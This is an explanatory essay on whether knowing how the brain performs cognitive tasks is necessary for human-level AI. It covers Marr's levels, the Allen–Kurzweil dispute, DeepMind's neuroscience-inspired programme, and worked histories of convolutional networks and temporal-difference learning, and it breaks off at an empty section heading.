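# Is understanding how the brain performs cognitive tasks the key to human-level AI?

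## What does it mean to understand a cognitive task at the algorithmic level?

A human-level AI could do the full range of human mental work about as well as people do, including seeing, remembering, planning, reasoning and learning a new trade. Researchers disagree about what it takes to build one. Some think what's missing is knowledge of the procedures the brain uses to perform cognitive tasks, and that AI can advance no faster than the search for those procedures. Others expect general learning methods to reach human level without this knowledge, given enough computing power and data. Still others would copy a brain part by part without explaining its procedures.

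Much of the dispute depends on what it means to know how the brain does something. A person might know which problem the brain is solving, the steps it takes to solve it, or the cells that carry out those steps. David Marr, a neuroscientist who worked on vision at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in the 1970s, separated these kinds of knowledge into three levels, and both sides of the debate still use his vocabulary.

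### Marr's cash register

Marr explained the levels with a supermarket cash register. The register adds, and we can explain why addition is the right operation without looking inside the machine. A customer who buys nothing should pay nothing. The total should not depend on the order in which the goods reach the cashier, or on whether the customer splits them into two piles and pays for each separately. Buying an item and then returning it for a refund should cost nothing. Marr pointed out that these conditions together define addition. This explanation belongs to the *computational level*, which covers what problem a system solves and why, but not how it solves it.

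To produce a total, the register also needs a way to represent numbers and a rule for combining them. Most registers use decimal digits and the method children learn at school, adding the rightmost column first and carrying one to the next column when the sum passes nine. The *algorithmic level* consists of the representations and step-by-step procedure a system uses to solve a problem, which here are the digits and the addition method. The *implementation level* consists of the physical parts that carry out the procedure, such as the gears of an old register or the transistors of a newer one.

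Several algorithms can usually solve the same problem. They may differ in how they represent information. Thirty-seven is 37 in decimal notation, 100101 in binary and XXXVII in Roman numerals, and the notation affects which operations are easy. Powers of ten are easy to spot in decimal and powers of two in binary, while multiplication is hard in Roman numerals. Even with the notation fixed, one still has to choose a procedure. Pillow (2024), in *Marr's three levels of analysis are not useful as a framework*, uses the example of sorting a list, for which computer science students learn quicksort, bubble sort and insertion sort. Bubble sort and insertion sort produce the same list by different steps. Bubble sort compares neighbouring items, swaps any pair that is out of order, and repeats the pass until no swaps remain. Insertion sort takes the items one by one and puts each in its place among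 those already sorted.

One algorithm can also have several implementations. A child adding on paper may follow the same procedure as the register's transistors. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), a paper on assessing consciousness in AI, gives another set of examples: Python code on a MacBook, C++ on a PC, and a person sorting index cards by hand.

Understanding a cognitive task at the algorithmic level means being able to write down the brain's representations and steps in enough detail that someone could run them on other hardware. Neuroscience has some examples of this, including how animals locate a sound by the tiny difference between its arrival times at the two ears. In 1948 the psychologist Lloyd Jeffress proposed that the signals from the two ears travel along delay lines, and that the place where they coincide indicates the sound's direction. Decades later, physiologists found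 evidence of such delay lines in the owl's brain stem. Pillow counts this as a success for Marr's advice to analyse the problem first and look for the circuit afterwards, and object recognition as a failure. Even stating precisely what problem a brain solves when it recognises a dog is difficult, and engineers had more success with learning methods run on large datasets than with Marr's own algorithms for vision.

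Pillow's deeper objection is that the levels may not be separable in a brain as they are in a digital computer. If the pattern of connections is itself the computation, as many who model the brain with neural networks believe, nobody can study the algorithm while ignoring the wiring. Some theorists go further and argue that in analogue computation the algorithm and its implementation are a single level. The number of levels is not settled either, and *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology* (Marr, 1976) listed four. Even Tomaso Poggio, who developed the scheme with Marr, no longer thinks that it strictly applies to the brain. *From Marr's Vision to the Problem of Human Intelligence* (Poggio, 2021) argues for working on all the levels together. If these critics are right, the brain's algorithms will be harder to extract than the cash register example suggests, and some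 may have no simple description separate from the circuit. The distinction is still useful for asking what an engineer needs to know, because the sound-localisation example shows that at least some of the brain's procedures can be described on their own.

### Doing a task and learning to do it

A child who can add has a procedure for adding, and also a way of learning that turned several months of lessons into that procedure. A *task algorithm* is the procedure that a mature brain or a trained network uses for one task, such as adding two numbers. A *learning algorithm* is the procedure by which experience changes a system so that it acquires task algorithms.

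Adam Marblestone, then working on neurobiology at MIT, drew this distinction between "computations" and "learning rules" in *A lightly-edited email conversation between Adam Marblestone and Holden Karnofsky* (2016). His example was the artificial neural network, a program made of many simple connected units. Engineers usually train the whole network by backpropagation, a method that works out how much each connection contributed to an error and adjusts it to make the error smaller. This one learning rule can produce a huge number of different computations inside the network, depending on the data and on how engineers arrange the units. Someone could therefore understand the learning algorithm completely and still know almost nothing about the task algorithms it has produced.

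Poggio (2012), in *The Levels of Understanding framework, revised*, proposed adding learning to Marr's scheme as a level above the computational one. This matters for the claim about AI because, as he observed, people who know how a system can learn to recognise objects can reproduce the ability in a machine without understanding the algorithms it ends up using. He extended the argument one level higher, to evolution, saying that someone who knew how to evolve a learning machine would not need to understand its learning algorithm. He still thought science needed the other levels. In the same paper he also dismissed deep learning networks as probably "just a distraction", which was a poor forecast, but his argument does not depend on it.

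Keith Nishihara, another of Marr's collaborators, told Poggio that learning is better seen as a second subject with three levels of its own: a mathematics of learning, particular learning algorithms, and the mechanisms in the cortex that implement them. This seems the cleaner view, and it implies that the phrase "understanding the brain at the algorithmic level" is ambiguous. It could mean understanding how the brain recognises faces or how it learns to recognise them, and evidence that AI needs one of these is not evidence that it needs the other.

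The makers of a trained network choose its training objective and can read every number in it, but they understand little of the procedure it uses. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) recommends starting from the well-understood objective to reason about the less understood behaviour that results. According to *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), the methods for explaining such systems still fall far short of accounting for everything the systems can do.

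### Matching the result and matching the method

A machine achieves a *performance match* when it does a task as well as people do, by any method, and a *process match* when it does the task by the same procedure people use. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Konrad Kording* (2019), the neuroscientist Konrad Kording made a similar distinction between replicating the inputs and outputs relevant to a task and replicating what happens inside a particular brain during the task. He thought replicating the inputs and outputs might be substantially easier, and gave chess as an example of a task where specialised methods work on limited hardware.

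Good answers alone do not show which algorithm produced them. Marr and Poggio wrote two different algorithms for stereo vision, the recovery of depth from the slightly different images in the two eyes. Experiments on human perception persuaded them that the brain does not use their 1976 algorithm but uses something roughly like their 1979 one. Such experiments are informative because different algorithms tend to fail in different ways when they are pushed to their limits or given incomplete information.

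People who speak of "emulating" human intelligence may have either kind of match in mind. In ordinary English, to emulate someone is to try to equal them, and a performance match is enough for that. Computer scientists use the word more strictly. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, define it by contrast with simulation. Let x(t) be the internal state of a system at time t and I its input. A rule f changes the state from one moment to the next, and a function g turns the state into an output:

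x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)),  O(t) = g(x(t)).

A second system, with its own state X, rule F and output function G, simulates the original if it starts from a matching state, receives the same inputs and produces the same outputs within some tolerance. It emulates the original only if F is also the same rule as f, up to a one-to-one relabelling of the states. Sandberg and Bostrom admit that a brain is probably too chaotic for anything to meet the strict definition for long, and suggest requiring only that the model's error be smaller than the brain's own noise.

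A process match is emulation at the level of the procedure. A performance match need not even be a simulation, because a chess program can equal a grandmaster while playing quite different moves. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025) illustrates the difference between simulation and emulation with a model built from a person's diary. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary omits, the model will most likely generate a plausible invented answer. A true emulation would retrieve the memory itself or report that there was none.

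Human-level AI, as defined at the start, means matching human performance across a very wide range of tasks. The goal doesn't include matching the brain's process, though doing so might turn out to be the only practical way to reach it. A system could also match that process without anyone understanding it. A network could learn the brain's way of adding during training, and a faithful copy of a brain would use it from the outset, even if nobody could write it down.

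### Four readings of the claim

The claim that understanding the brain's algorithms is "the key" to human-level AI can mean at least four things, and an observation that refutes one may not affect another.

Calling this understanding the key may mean that it is *necessary*, so that nobody will build a human-level machine until somebody can state how the brain performs its tasks. A machine that matched people at all cognitive tasks before anyone had worked out the brain's procedures would refute this. A machine that did so only at chess would refute it only for chess, and a defender could always maintain the claim for the remaining tasks. But each task that machines come to perform by some other method makes it less plausible that the rest are different in kind.

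A separate claim is that this understanding is *sufficient*, meaning that engineers who had the procedures could build the machine. Evidence against it would be a procedure that researchers can state in full but cannot run at a useful speed, or one that works only after a lifetime of experience that no machine has had. Kording's estimates show that speed could be a problem. He assumed about 10¹¹ neurons, each with 10³ synapses (connections) and firing ten times a second. If each neuron did only trivial arithmetic, the brain would perform about 10¹⁵ multiplications a second, which he called manageable. If each neuron is more like a small network, the figure rises by a factor of about 10⁵, to 10²⁰, and engineers might then have a complete description of the brain's algorithms but no hardware able to run them.

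On the *bottleneck* reading, understanding how the brain performs cognitive tasks is the last requirement to be met for human-level AI, so it determines when human-level AI arrives. Any evidence that this understanding is unnecessary is also evidence against this reading. Even if the understanding is necessary, the reading is wrong if neuroscientists discover the algorithms and human-level AI still has to wait for chips, data or money. Some evidence is available before human-level AI arrives, because if a lack of understanding is holding AI back, progress should speed up after discoveries about the brain, and extra computing power should bring little progress without them.

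The mildest reading is that studying the brain is the *fastest route* to human-level AI. Hassabis, Kumaran and colleagues (2017) argue for something close to this in *Neuroscience-Inspired Artificial Intelligence*. They reason that the space of possible designs for an intelligent machine is vast and probably contains few that work, so it makes sense to examine the only example known to exist. They expect neuroscience to "accelerate and guide" AI research, but don't strictly require AI to resemble biology. Success by some other method would refute their view only if it came sooner than a serious attempt to learn from the brain would have, which is hard to establish after the fact. Poggio (2021) likewise describes the study of the brain as a bet on the best way to develop AI. He reports that Demis Hassabis, then head of the AI company DeepMind, had raised his estimate of the chance that engineers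 would succeed without help from neuroscience from 10% to about 50%. Both estimates are above zero, so neither is consistent with believing that understanding the brain is strictly necessary.

### Three routes to human-level AI

Researchers who want to understand a cognitive task at the algorithmic level try to discover the procedure the brain uses to perform it, then write that procedure as software. They need to know the algorithm beforehand, but Hassabis and colleagues think they can ignore most of the detail of how neurons carry it out.

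People who rely on learning at scale take a general learning algorithm and improve its results by *scaling*, or giving it more computation, data and parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network). They need to know in advance a learning algorithm that works and an objective to train it on, but they don't need to describe the task algorithms, which can emerge in training.

The third option is *whole brain emulation*, in which engineers scan a particular brain and run a model built from its measured parts and connections. They need to know what the parts are, how each responds to its neighbours and how much detail is enough. Sandberg and Bostrom concede that the engineers would also need some understanding of what the parts are for, at least to recognise which measurements matter.

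## Why think this understanding is the main bottleneck?

The case for treating the brain's algorithms as the bottleneck has five premises, which its defenders usually offer a few at a time.

1. Human-level intelligence needs the right software as well as fast enough hardware.
2. The space of possible programs is vast, and very few of them would produce intelligence.
3. The human brain is the only known example of a system that works.
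4. The brain's algorithms can run on a computer, and engineers can leave its biology behind.
5. We know very few of those algorithms.

Defenders conclude that human-level AI is waiting for somebody to work out how the brain does its tasks.

The five premises make the brain a sensible place to look for the right software. But understanding the brain is a bottleneck only if every other way of finding that software would take longer, and none of the premises implies that. Most critics of the argument attack this unstated assumption, and some also reject a premise.

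Researchers who expect scaling to succeed agree that a fast computer is useless without the right program, but they think training can find that program without anyone knowing it in advance.

A program one million bytes long has eight million bits, so there are 2^8,000,000 possible programs of that length, a number with about 2.4 million digits. *To advance artificial intelligence, reverse-engineer the brain* (2018), by the MIT neuroscientist James DiCarlo, compares engineers' search to looking for a needle in a haystack. That objection would be strong if engineers tried programs at random, but training reduces error in small steps, so it can succeed if a series of such steps leads to a good program. Advocates of scaling are betting that such a series exists, and if they are right, the rarity of good programs matters much less.

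Critics can also accept that the brain is the only working example but deny that engineers have to follow it. *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI*, an essay from the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group, compares a list of differences between brains and artificial neural networks with a similar list for birds and flying machines. Birds flap their wings, for instance, while aeroplanes have propellers and fixed wings. Someone could have argued from such differences, wrongly, that aeroplanes would never fly.

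The premise that engineers can leave out the biology is more open to doubt. Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That's OK* (2025) describes many types of neurons, each with thousands of connections, in networks whose behaviour depends on many molecules released at precise times. If those molecules take part in the computation, an engineer who ignores them loses part of the algorithm. Pillow's doubt that anyone can separate a brain's algorithm from its wiring is another objection to this premise.

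Few people claim that we already know most of the brain's algorithms. The futurist Ray Kurzweil expected us to learn them soon, and others think we can do without them. Cannon (2011) argued in a post on his personal blog, *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, that scanning lets us simulate systems we don't understand. He could accept all five premises and still reject the conclusion.

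### A program built from people's spoken reasoning

In 1957, Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and the programmer Cliff Shaw started work on the General Problem Solver, an early attempt to build AI from the procedures people use. Newell and Simon gave students logic exercises and asked them to think aloud. They looked for a procedure in the transcripts, wrote it as a program, and compared the program's steps with the students' remarks, because they wanted the program to work through problems the way the students did as well as get the right answers.

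They arrived at a procedure called *means-ends analysis*. The program compares the current state with the goal, picks out a difference, and looks for an operation that reduces it. Suppose the task is to turn "R and (if not P, then Q)" into "(Q or P) and R" using a fixed list of rewrite rules. R is on the wrong side, so the program swaps the two halves. The bracket contains an "if" where the goal has an "or", so the program applies the rule that turns "if not P, then Q" into "P or Q". Then it swaps P and Q. When a useful rule doesn't fit the current expression, the program sets a subgoal of changing the expression so that the rule fits.

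The same method could solve puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of discs between pegs without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. This is some evidence that a computer can run a human procedure without the biology. But the program was less general than its name suggested, because researchers had to supply the objects, the permitted operations, and a table showing which operations reduced which differences for each new kind of problem.

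Spoken reports also leave out whatever people can't put into words. A student can explain why she swapped two halves of an expression, but not how she recognised her teacher that morning. DiCarlo compares intelligence to a skyscraper built from layers of algorithms. The floors above the street are the reasoning we are partly aware of, which he says inspired the AI of the 1950s. The basement and foundations are where we recognise faces, follow one voice at a party and learn physics by playing with toys. On his account, early AI researchers were right to study human intelligence but saw too little of it. Someone who favours learning at scale could reply that the mistake was writing down task algorithms at all, whichever layer they came from. The limits of the General Problem Solver fit both explanations.

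### The complexity brake

The argument came up again in a dispute about when machines would surpass all human capabilities, an event Kurzweil and the writer Vernor Vinge called the singularity. Kurzweil had predicted that accelerating progress would bring it about by 2045. Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and his colleague Mark Greaves replied in *The Singularity Isn't Near* (2011) that it might happen one day but would take much longer.

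Allen and Greaves based their case mainly on software. Kurzweil's forecasts relied on steady exponential trends such as the growth in chip speed, but Allen and Greaves did not think science progressed that way. They argued that important ideas come irregularly and unpredictably, and that a new theory sometimes makes researchers reconsider things they thought they had settled. Their examples from neuroscience included long-term potentiation, the lasting strengthening of a synapse after heavy use, and the discovery that areas of the cortex are organised in columns.

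They also argued that progress tends to slow itself down, which they called the *complexity brake*. As scientists study a natural system more deeply, they need more specialised knowledge to describe what they find, and their theories become more complicated. Their main example was the brain. The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011) quotes Allen and Greaves as writing that closer study keeps revealing more variation among neurons, so the brain's structure becomes harder to understand as knowledge of it grows.

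This may fairly describe what happens when scientists catalogue the brain's parts, but complicated tissue can run a simple algorithm. The owl's brain stem is intricate, yet Jeffress's account of how delay lines locate a sound fits in a sentence or two. The complexity brake is a serious obstacle for AI only if the brain's algorithms are about as complicated as the tissue that runs them, and Allen and Greaves did not show that they are.

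### One route or three?

Allen and Greaves sometimes wrote as if understanding were the only way forward. They said that without a deep scientific understanding of cognition, "we can't create the software that could spark the singularity." A commenter in a forum thread on the article, *Why the singularity is hard and won’t be happening on schedule*, complained that Allen focused too much on replicating human intelligence as a prerequisite.

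AI Impacts, a project that studies when advanced AI might arrive, summarizes a broader argument from the article in *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* (2015). In its summary, the software could come from a detailed scientific understanding of the brain, from duplicating brains, or from building something equivalent from scratch. Allen expected none of these to succeed by 2045. Understanding the brain in time would require a massive acceleration in neuroscience. Duplicating it would require knowledge of how its parts behave, which was also scarce. AI research seemed far from building an equivalent, and he thought the complexity brake applied there too.

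With three routes, the timing works out differently. Let H be the date when hardware is fast enough, and let U, C and S be the dates when understanding the brain, copying it and building from scratch would each deliver the software. Human-level AI then arrives at

T = max(H, min(U, C, S)).

We take the minimum because any one of the three routes is enough, and the maximum because the hardware must be ready too. Understanding the brain sets the date only if U comes after H and no later than either C or S. So anyone who calls it the bottleneck has to show that it will be the quickest of the three routes, or that the other two can't succeed without it.

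Allen and Greaves did argue that copying the brain depends on some kind of understanding. In a passage quoted in Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity*, they pointed out that a complete diagram of a bird's anatomy would not be enough to simulate its flight, because one also needs to know how the parts work together. This applies to simulating a bird, but an engineer who only wants to fly can build an aeroplane. Copying a brain would require knowing how a neuron responds to its inputs, but one could know that without knowing how the brain adds two numbers.

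As for building from scratch, the "deep understanding of cognition" they called for might come from psychology or from AI research itself. So even if they were right that every route needs understanding, it need not be understanding of the brain's task algorithms. Their case against 2045 doesn't depend on that stronger claim, because it works if all three routes are slow, each for its own reasons.

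### Kurzweil's reply

Kurzweil (2011) replied about a week later in *Kurzweil responds*. He complained that Allen had apparently not read his 2005 book, *The Singularity Is Near*, and had cited only an essay from 2001. He also argued that the complexity brake confuses the details of a system with the system as a whole. To model a pancreas, he said, one need not simulate every structure inside every cell. It is enough to understand how one insulin-producing cell works, describe its function in simplified form, and extend that description to a large group of such cells.

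Allen and Greaves had stressed how much the brain's structures differ from one another. Kurzweil's other main argument, in reply, was that the brain's design can't contain more information than the genome that specifies it. He estimated that the genome compresses to about 50 million bytes and that roughly half of this concerns the brain. He argued that a separate design for every circuit would require vastly more information.

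This limit holds only for what a brain starts with. An adult's way of doing long division comes from lessons as well as genes, and Kurzweil granted that experience adds a great deal of information. His argument therefore suggests that the brain's learning algorithm and initial wiring have a fairly short description, but it supports much weaker conclusions about the algorithms for particular tasks. Even a short description can be hard to find, since 25 million bytes, or 200 million bits, allows 2^200,000,000 possibilities.

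About fifteen months later, in Fortune's interview *Can we reverse engineer the brain* (2013), Kurzweil claimed that the whole neocortex, which he put at 80% of the human brain, "all runs the same algorithm". He described it as about 300 million copies of a pattern-recognising module, each with roughly 100 neurons. If he is right, there would be far less to discover than Allen supposed. He acknowledged that much of neuroscience assumes instead that different regions run different algorithms for different functions.

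Despite their disagreement, Kurzweil and Allen both expected the algorithms for human-level AI to come from the brain, though Kurzweil expected them much sooner. In a remark quoted in The Scientist's *Speaking of Science*, he predicted that by 2029 researchers would have reverse-engineered and simulated all the brain's regions, and that this would supply the software for machines with human subtlety.

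AI Impacts concluded that Allen had not given enough evidence to settle how soon brain science will advance far enough. He said that it was moving slowly and had far to go, but without comparable measures of speed and distance, nobody can say whether it will get there by 2045. AI Impacts asked for measures of past achievements and rates of progress in both brain science and AI, and noted that people with at least as much expertise disagreed with Allen. I don't count Kurzweil's chip trends as support for Allen, because they measure hardware and also don't show how long brain science will take.

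### DeepMind's programme of 2017

The 2017 paper by Hassabis and colleagues at DeepMind is more specific about what engineers should take from the brain. They argue that good designs are rare and that the brain is the only proof one exists. They want to learn its algorithms, architectures, functions and representations, which belong roughly to Marr's computational and algorithmic levels. They contrast this with the Blue Brain Project, which tried to mimic neural circuits in detail, and with neuromorphic computing, which builds hardware modelled on them. They argue that general mechanisms are easier to transfer and leave engineers free to use whatever computers do well.

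They see two uses for such knowledge: as a source of new algorithms, and as a check on algorithms that engineers have already invented on their own. If a method performs worse than its designers hoped, but neuroscientists then find that something like it is central to how the brain works, the designers would have a reason to keep improving it rather than give up.

The paper also describes what was still missing in 2017. People can recognize new examples of an unfamiliar handwritten character after seeing it once, which was difficult for classical AI systems. People who can drive a car or chair a meeting can usually cope with an unfamiliar vehicle or social situation, but according to the paper, nobody knew how humans or other animals achieve this kind of transfer. The hippocampus, a brain region involved in memory, seemed to help animals plan by playing out possible futures, but researchers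 were unsure what drives this process.

Hassabis and colleagues saw a possible lead on transfer in the *grid code*. The entorhinal cortex, a region next to the hippocampus, has cells that fire at locations forming a hexagonal grid as an animal moves around. A 2016 brain-imaging study found signs of a similar code in people sorting abstract categories, so the brain might use the same mechanism to organise ideas as it does to map space. An engineer could try to build such a code into a program without copying the neurons that produce it. Hassabis and colleagues warned that the finding needed much more work.

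Some of the paper's wording suggests that AI researchers need to study the brain. It predicts that ideas from neuroscience will become "increasingly indispensable", and Hassabis, Summerfield and Botvinick (2017) wrote in *AI and Neuroscience*, a blog post for a wider audience, that neuroscience would become indispensable for problems such as efficient learning and imagination. Their remark that biological plausibility is "a guide, not a strict requirement" does not settle whether studying the brain is necessary, since it concerns whether an AI system must resemble a brain. Building a very unbrainlike machine could still require studying brains first.

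Their argument, however, supports only the claim that neuroscience is useful to AI. They say that what works is ultimately all that matters in engineering, and they conclude that insights from neuroscience will "expedite" progress. They also observe that neuroscience has rarely given AI researchers a complete solution to reimplement, and has more often suggested questions and first leads, as with the replay of stored experiences in game-playing programs. If partial hints were enough in the past, a full account of the brain's algorithms may not be needed in future. They come closest to claiming that neuroscience is necessary when they discuss planning, where they say a general solution "will require understanding" how a system can learn rich models of its world from experience. But engineers might gain this understanding of learning from their own experiments.

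DiCarlo went further the following year, calling reverse-engineering the brain "the way forward" for AI and crediting the rise of deep learning to a new understanding of just one layer of human intelligence, visual perception. Yet even he described a race between reverse engineering and "forward engineering that ignores the brain", which suggests that either approach could succeed. He also said that no artificial system could use language to communicate, write poetry to express how it feels, or create mathematics to build things. Language models have since weakened the first example considerably, and their makers did not have to work out how the brain produces a sentence.

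Hassabis's more recent comments also fit the view that understanding the brain is useful for building AI better than the view that it is necessary. *Why AI Still Cannot Match the Human Brain*, in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, reports that at the 2026 India AI Impact Summit in New Delhi he credited the brain with inspiring neural networks, reinforcement learning (learning from rewards) and episodic memory in AI. He said the brain remains far more sample-efficient, meaning it needs much less experience to reach a given level of skill, and "doesn't need the entire internet to learn." He thought artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, might be five to eight years away.

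He named three remaining gaps. AI systems stop learning after training, can't plan over years, and sometimes fail at easy versions of problems they can otherwise solve. The 2017 paper had already listed continual learning and planning among the areas where neuroscience could help. In New Delhi, he described an approach that combines foundation models (large networks trained on broad data) with planning techniques from game-playing systems. He was almost certain that foundation models would be a critical part of the first AGI, but unsure whether they would be enough by themselves.

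## How much of today's AI came from knowing how brains work?

Hassabis said in New Delhi that the brain inspired neural networks, reinforcement learning and episodic memory in AI. The published record is good enough to check this historical claim. In *NeuroAI and Beyond* (April 2026), Zador, Fellous and colleagues make a stronger one, that the major leaps in AI "share a common origin: neuroscience", and that each began with a specific finding about the brain, which engineers turned into an algorithm.

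For each invention, we can ask what people already knew about the brain, what the engineers took from that knowledge, and whether they took an algorithm or only a loose idea.

The earliest idea AI took from the study of brains dates from 1943. That year, Quanta Magazine recounts, Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts treated each neuron as a logic device that is either on or off, and argued that a network of such devices could carry out simple calculations. In 1958 Frank Rosenblatt turned the model neuron into a machine that learned. From this work and its successors, AI took the idea of a network of simple units that stores what it has learned in the strengths of its connections. Nobody at the time knew how a brain recognised a face or added two numbers, and the model neuron didn't explain either.

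### Convolutional networks

A convolutional network is a neural network, used mostly for images, that checks every part of its input for the same small patterns. Its history begins with David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel, who recorded from single cells in the visual cortex of cats while showing the animals spots and bars of light. In 1959 they described "simple cells", each of which responds to light in one part of the visual field. Light in one region of that part excites the cell, and light in a neighbouring region inhibits it. They later described "complex cells", which respond to a similar pattern over a range of positions, as if each were pooling the signals of many simple cells.

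In 1980 Kunihiko Fukushima built the neocognitron, a network that alternated layers modelled on these two types of cell. In 1989 Yann LeCun and colleagues developed the first practical convolutional network, which they trained by backpropagation to read handwritten digits.

The core operation slides a small set of weights, called a filter, across the input. At each position i the network multiplies the weights w by the inputs x beneath them and adds up the results:

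y(i) = Σₖ w(k) · x(i + k).

Suppose a filter with the two weights −1 and +1 slides along a row of six pixels with brightness 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1. At each position it subtracts one pixel from the next, which gives 0, 0, 1, 0, 0. The 1 marks the edge between dark and light. If the edge moves two pixels to the left, the row becomes 0, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 and the output becomes 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, so the same filter still detects the edge. A pooling step then keeps only the largest output in each neighbourhood. If the neighbourhood covers the whole row, the result is 1 both times, so later layers receive a signal that there is an edge but not its exact position. For a real image the filter is a small square of weights, and training sets their values.

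A filter's positive weights correspond to the exciting region of one of Hubel and Wiesel's simple cells, and its negative weights to the inhibiting region. Pooling does roughly what complex cells seemed to do. Hassabis and colleagues say that recordings from these cells directly inspired pooling and several related operations.

Gershman (2024), in *What have we learned about artificial intelligence from studying the brain?*, found that the most useful feature of convolutional networks contradicts the 1959 paper. In a convolutional layer, all units that use the same filter are shifted copies of one another, but the cells Hubel and Wiesel recorded were not. Their receptive fields differed in shape, and in size from 4 to 10 degrees of visual angle. Some cells responded only to the left eye, some only to the right, and some to both. In 1974, Hubel and Wiesel also found that the fields grow larger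 away from the centre of gaze.

Engineers gained a great deal by ignoring this. If all the copies share one set of weights, the network has far fewer numbers to learn. LeCun's 1989 network had 64,660 connections but only 9,760 independent parameters. With a separate weight for each connection, it would have needed far more training examples.

So the cat recordings helped engineers design a better learner, with layers of local filters followed by pooling. They didn't show engineers how a brain recognises a 7, and the learner found the task algorithm itself. Even the first stage of visual processing remained poorly understood after convolutional networks worked. In 2006, Bruno Olshausen and David Field published a chapter on the primary visual cortex (V1) titled "What Is the Other 85 Percent of V1 Doing?"

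### Temporal-difference learning

Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto developed temporal-difference (TD) learning, a method for predicting future reward, in the 1980s. Rewards often arrive long after the events that led to them, so a TD learner adjusts its predictions whenever a later one differs from an earlier one, without waiting for the final outcome. Similarly, a chess player who is about to lose her queen can regret her last move before the game ends. Programs that play backgammon and Go, and others that control robots, have used TD learning or related methods.

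The learner keeps a value V for each state, which is its estimate of the reward still to come. When it moves from one state to the next, it computes an error:

δ = r + γV(next state) − V(state).

Here r is the reward the learner receives on the way, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count. The error δ is positive if things go better than the prediction V(state) and negative if they go worse. The learner multiplies δ by a learning rate and adds the result to V(state).

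Suppose a tone sounds at an unpredictable moment and a drop of juice worth 1 follows. Let γ be 1 and the learning rate 0.5, and start V(tone) at 0. Since the animal can't tell when the tone will come, we hold the value of waiting for it at 0 throughout. The trial ends with the juice, so the state after the juice also has a value of 0.

On the first trial, V(tone) is still 0, so the error when the tone sounds is 0 + 0 − 0 = 0. The juice then produces an error of 1 + 0 − 0 = 1, and the learner adds half of this to V(tone), raising it to 0.5. On the second trial, the move from waiting to the tone produces an error of 0 + 0.5 − 0 = 0.5, and the error from the juice falls to 1 + 0 − 0.5 = 0.5.

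| Trial | V(tone) before | Error at the tone | Error at the juice | V(tone) after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.875 |

Over many trials, the error moves from the juice to the tone, until it is close to 1 at the tone and close to 0 at the juice. If the juice doesn't arrive on the fourth trial, the error at that moment is 0 + 0 − 0.875 = −0.875.

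In the 1990s, Wolfram Schultz recorded dopamine neurons in the midbrains of monkeys and found the same pattern. The neurons fired in a burst when juice came unexpectedly. Once a monkey had learned that a cue predicted juice, they fired at the cue instead of the juice. If the juice didn't come, their firing dropped at the moment it was due. *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* (1997), by Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague, described the match between this firing and the TD error.

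Temporal-difference (TD) learning is one of the best cases of a brain signal matching a term in an algorithm, but the algorithm came first. Sutton published the general theory in 1988. Even Zador and colleagues, who list TD learning among the leaps that began in neuroscience, say that Sutton and Barto had "independently formalized the same signal". That doesn't fit their claim that engineers extracted each advance from a finding about the brain.

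Experiments on animal behaviour are a more likely source of TD learning. In second-order conditioning, an animal that has learned to associate a cue with a reward also learns to respond to a second cue that comes before the first, even though the second never comes just before the reward. TD learning explains this. If a light now precedes the tone from our example and no juice follows, the error when the tone sounds is 0 + 0.875 − 0 = 0.875, and the light acquires a value of about 0.44. Hassabis and colleagues cite this effect as evidence that work on TD methods was "inextricably intertwined" with research on conditioning.

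Gershman accepts the influence but thinks it was weak. He compares Sutton and Barto's 1981 paper on conditioning with a chapter they wrote in 1990. Both rest on largely the same experiments, but only the chapter uses TD learning. He argues that if the data had suggested the algorithm, they could have found it in 1981. In between, they gradually worked out the structure of the reinforcement learning problem. His argument isn't quite decisive, since the experiments may have shown them what a good theory had to explain even if they didn't supply one. But conditioning experiments measure behavior, and nobody needed to know what an animal's neurons were doing to invent TD learning.

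### From one prediction to many

An ordinary TD learner keeps one number for each state, the average future reward it expects. It can't distinguish a certain reward of 1 from a coin toss that gives 0 or 2. In 2017 Marc Bellemare, Will Dabney and Rémi Munos of DeepMind published *A Distributional Perspective on Reinforcement Learning*, in which a program learned the probabilities of different amounts of future reward as well as their average. It played Atari video games better than programs that learned only the average. They justified the method on mathematical and practical grounds.

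One way to learn such a distribution is to run many predictors that adjust differently when rewards are above or below their predictions. Suppose an optimistic predictor uses a learning rate three times as high for positive errors as for negative ones. On the coin toss, its prediction V settles where the upward and downward adjustments balance, at 3 × (2 − V) = V, which gives V = 1.5. A pessimistic predictor with the opposite bias settles at 2 − V = 3V, so V = 0.5. A reward of exactly 1 then gives the optimistic predictor an error of −0.5 and the pessimistic one an error of +0.5. Together, the predictions reflect how spread out the rewards are.

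This suggested a way to test whether all dopamine neurons carry the same error. If they did, they should all switch from a dip in firing to a burst at about the same size of reward. In *A distributional code for value in dopamine-based reinforcement learning* (2020), Dabney, Zeb Kurth-Nelson and colleagues examined recordings from mice given one of seven amounts of reward at random. They reported that different neurons switched at different amounts. Neurons that switched at larger rewards also tended to react more strongly to good surprises than to bad ones, as the theory predicts.

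Engineering clearly came first here, because the researchers knew to look for this variation only after engineers had built a program that worked. Gershman thinks this order is common. If the brain seems to use an algorithm that engineers have already proposed, he takes that as a good clue that the algorithm is on the right track, though such evidence is neither necessary nor sufficient. He also argues that researchers can't read the brain's principles directly off recordings, and that neuroscientists took many of their best theories from outside biology, including information theory, Fourier analysis and statistical mechanics. If he is right, the bottleneck argument is partly backwards, because neuroscientists may need ideas from engineering to work out the brain's algorithms.

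### Experience replay

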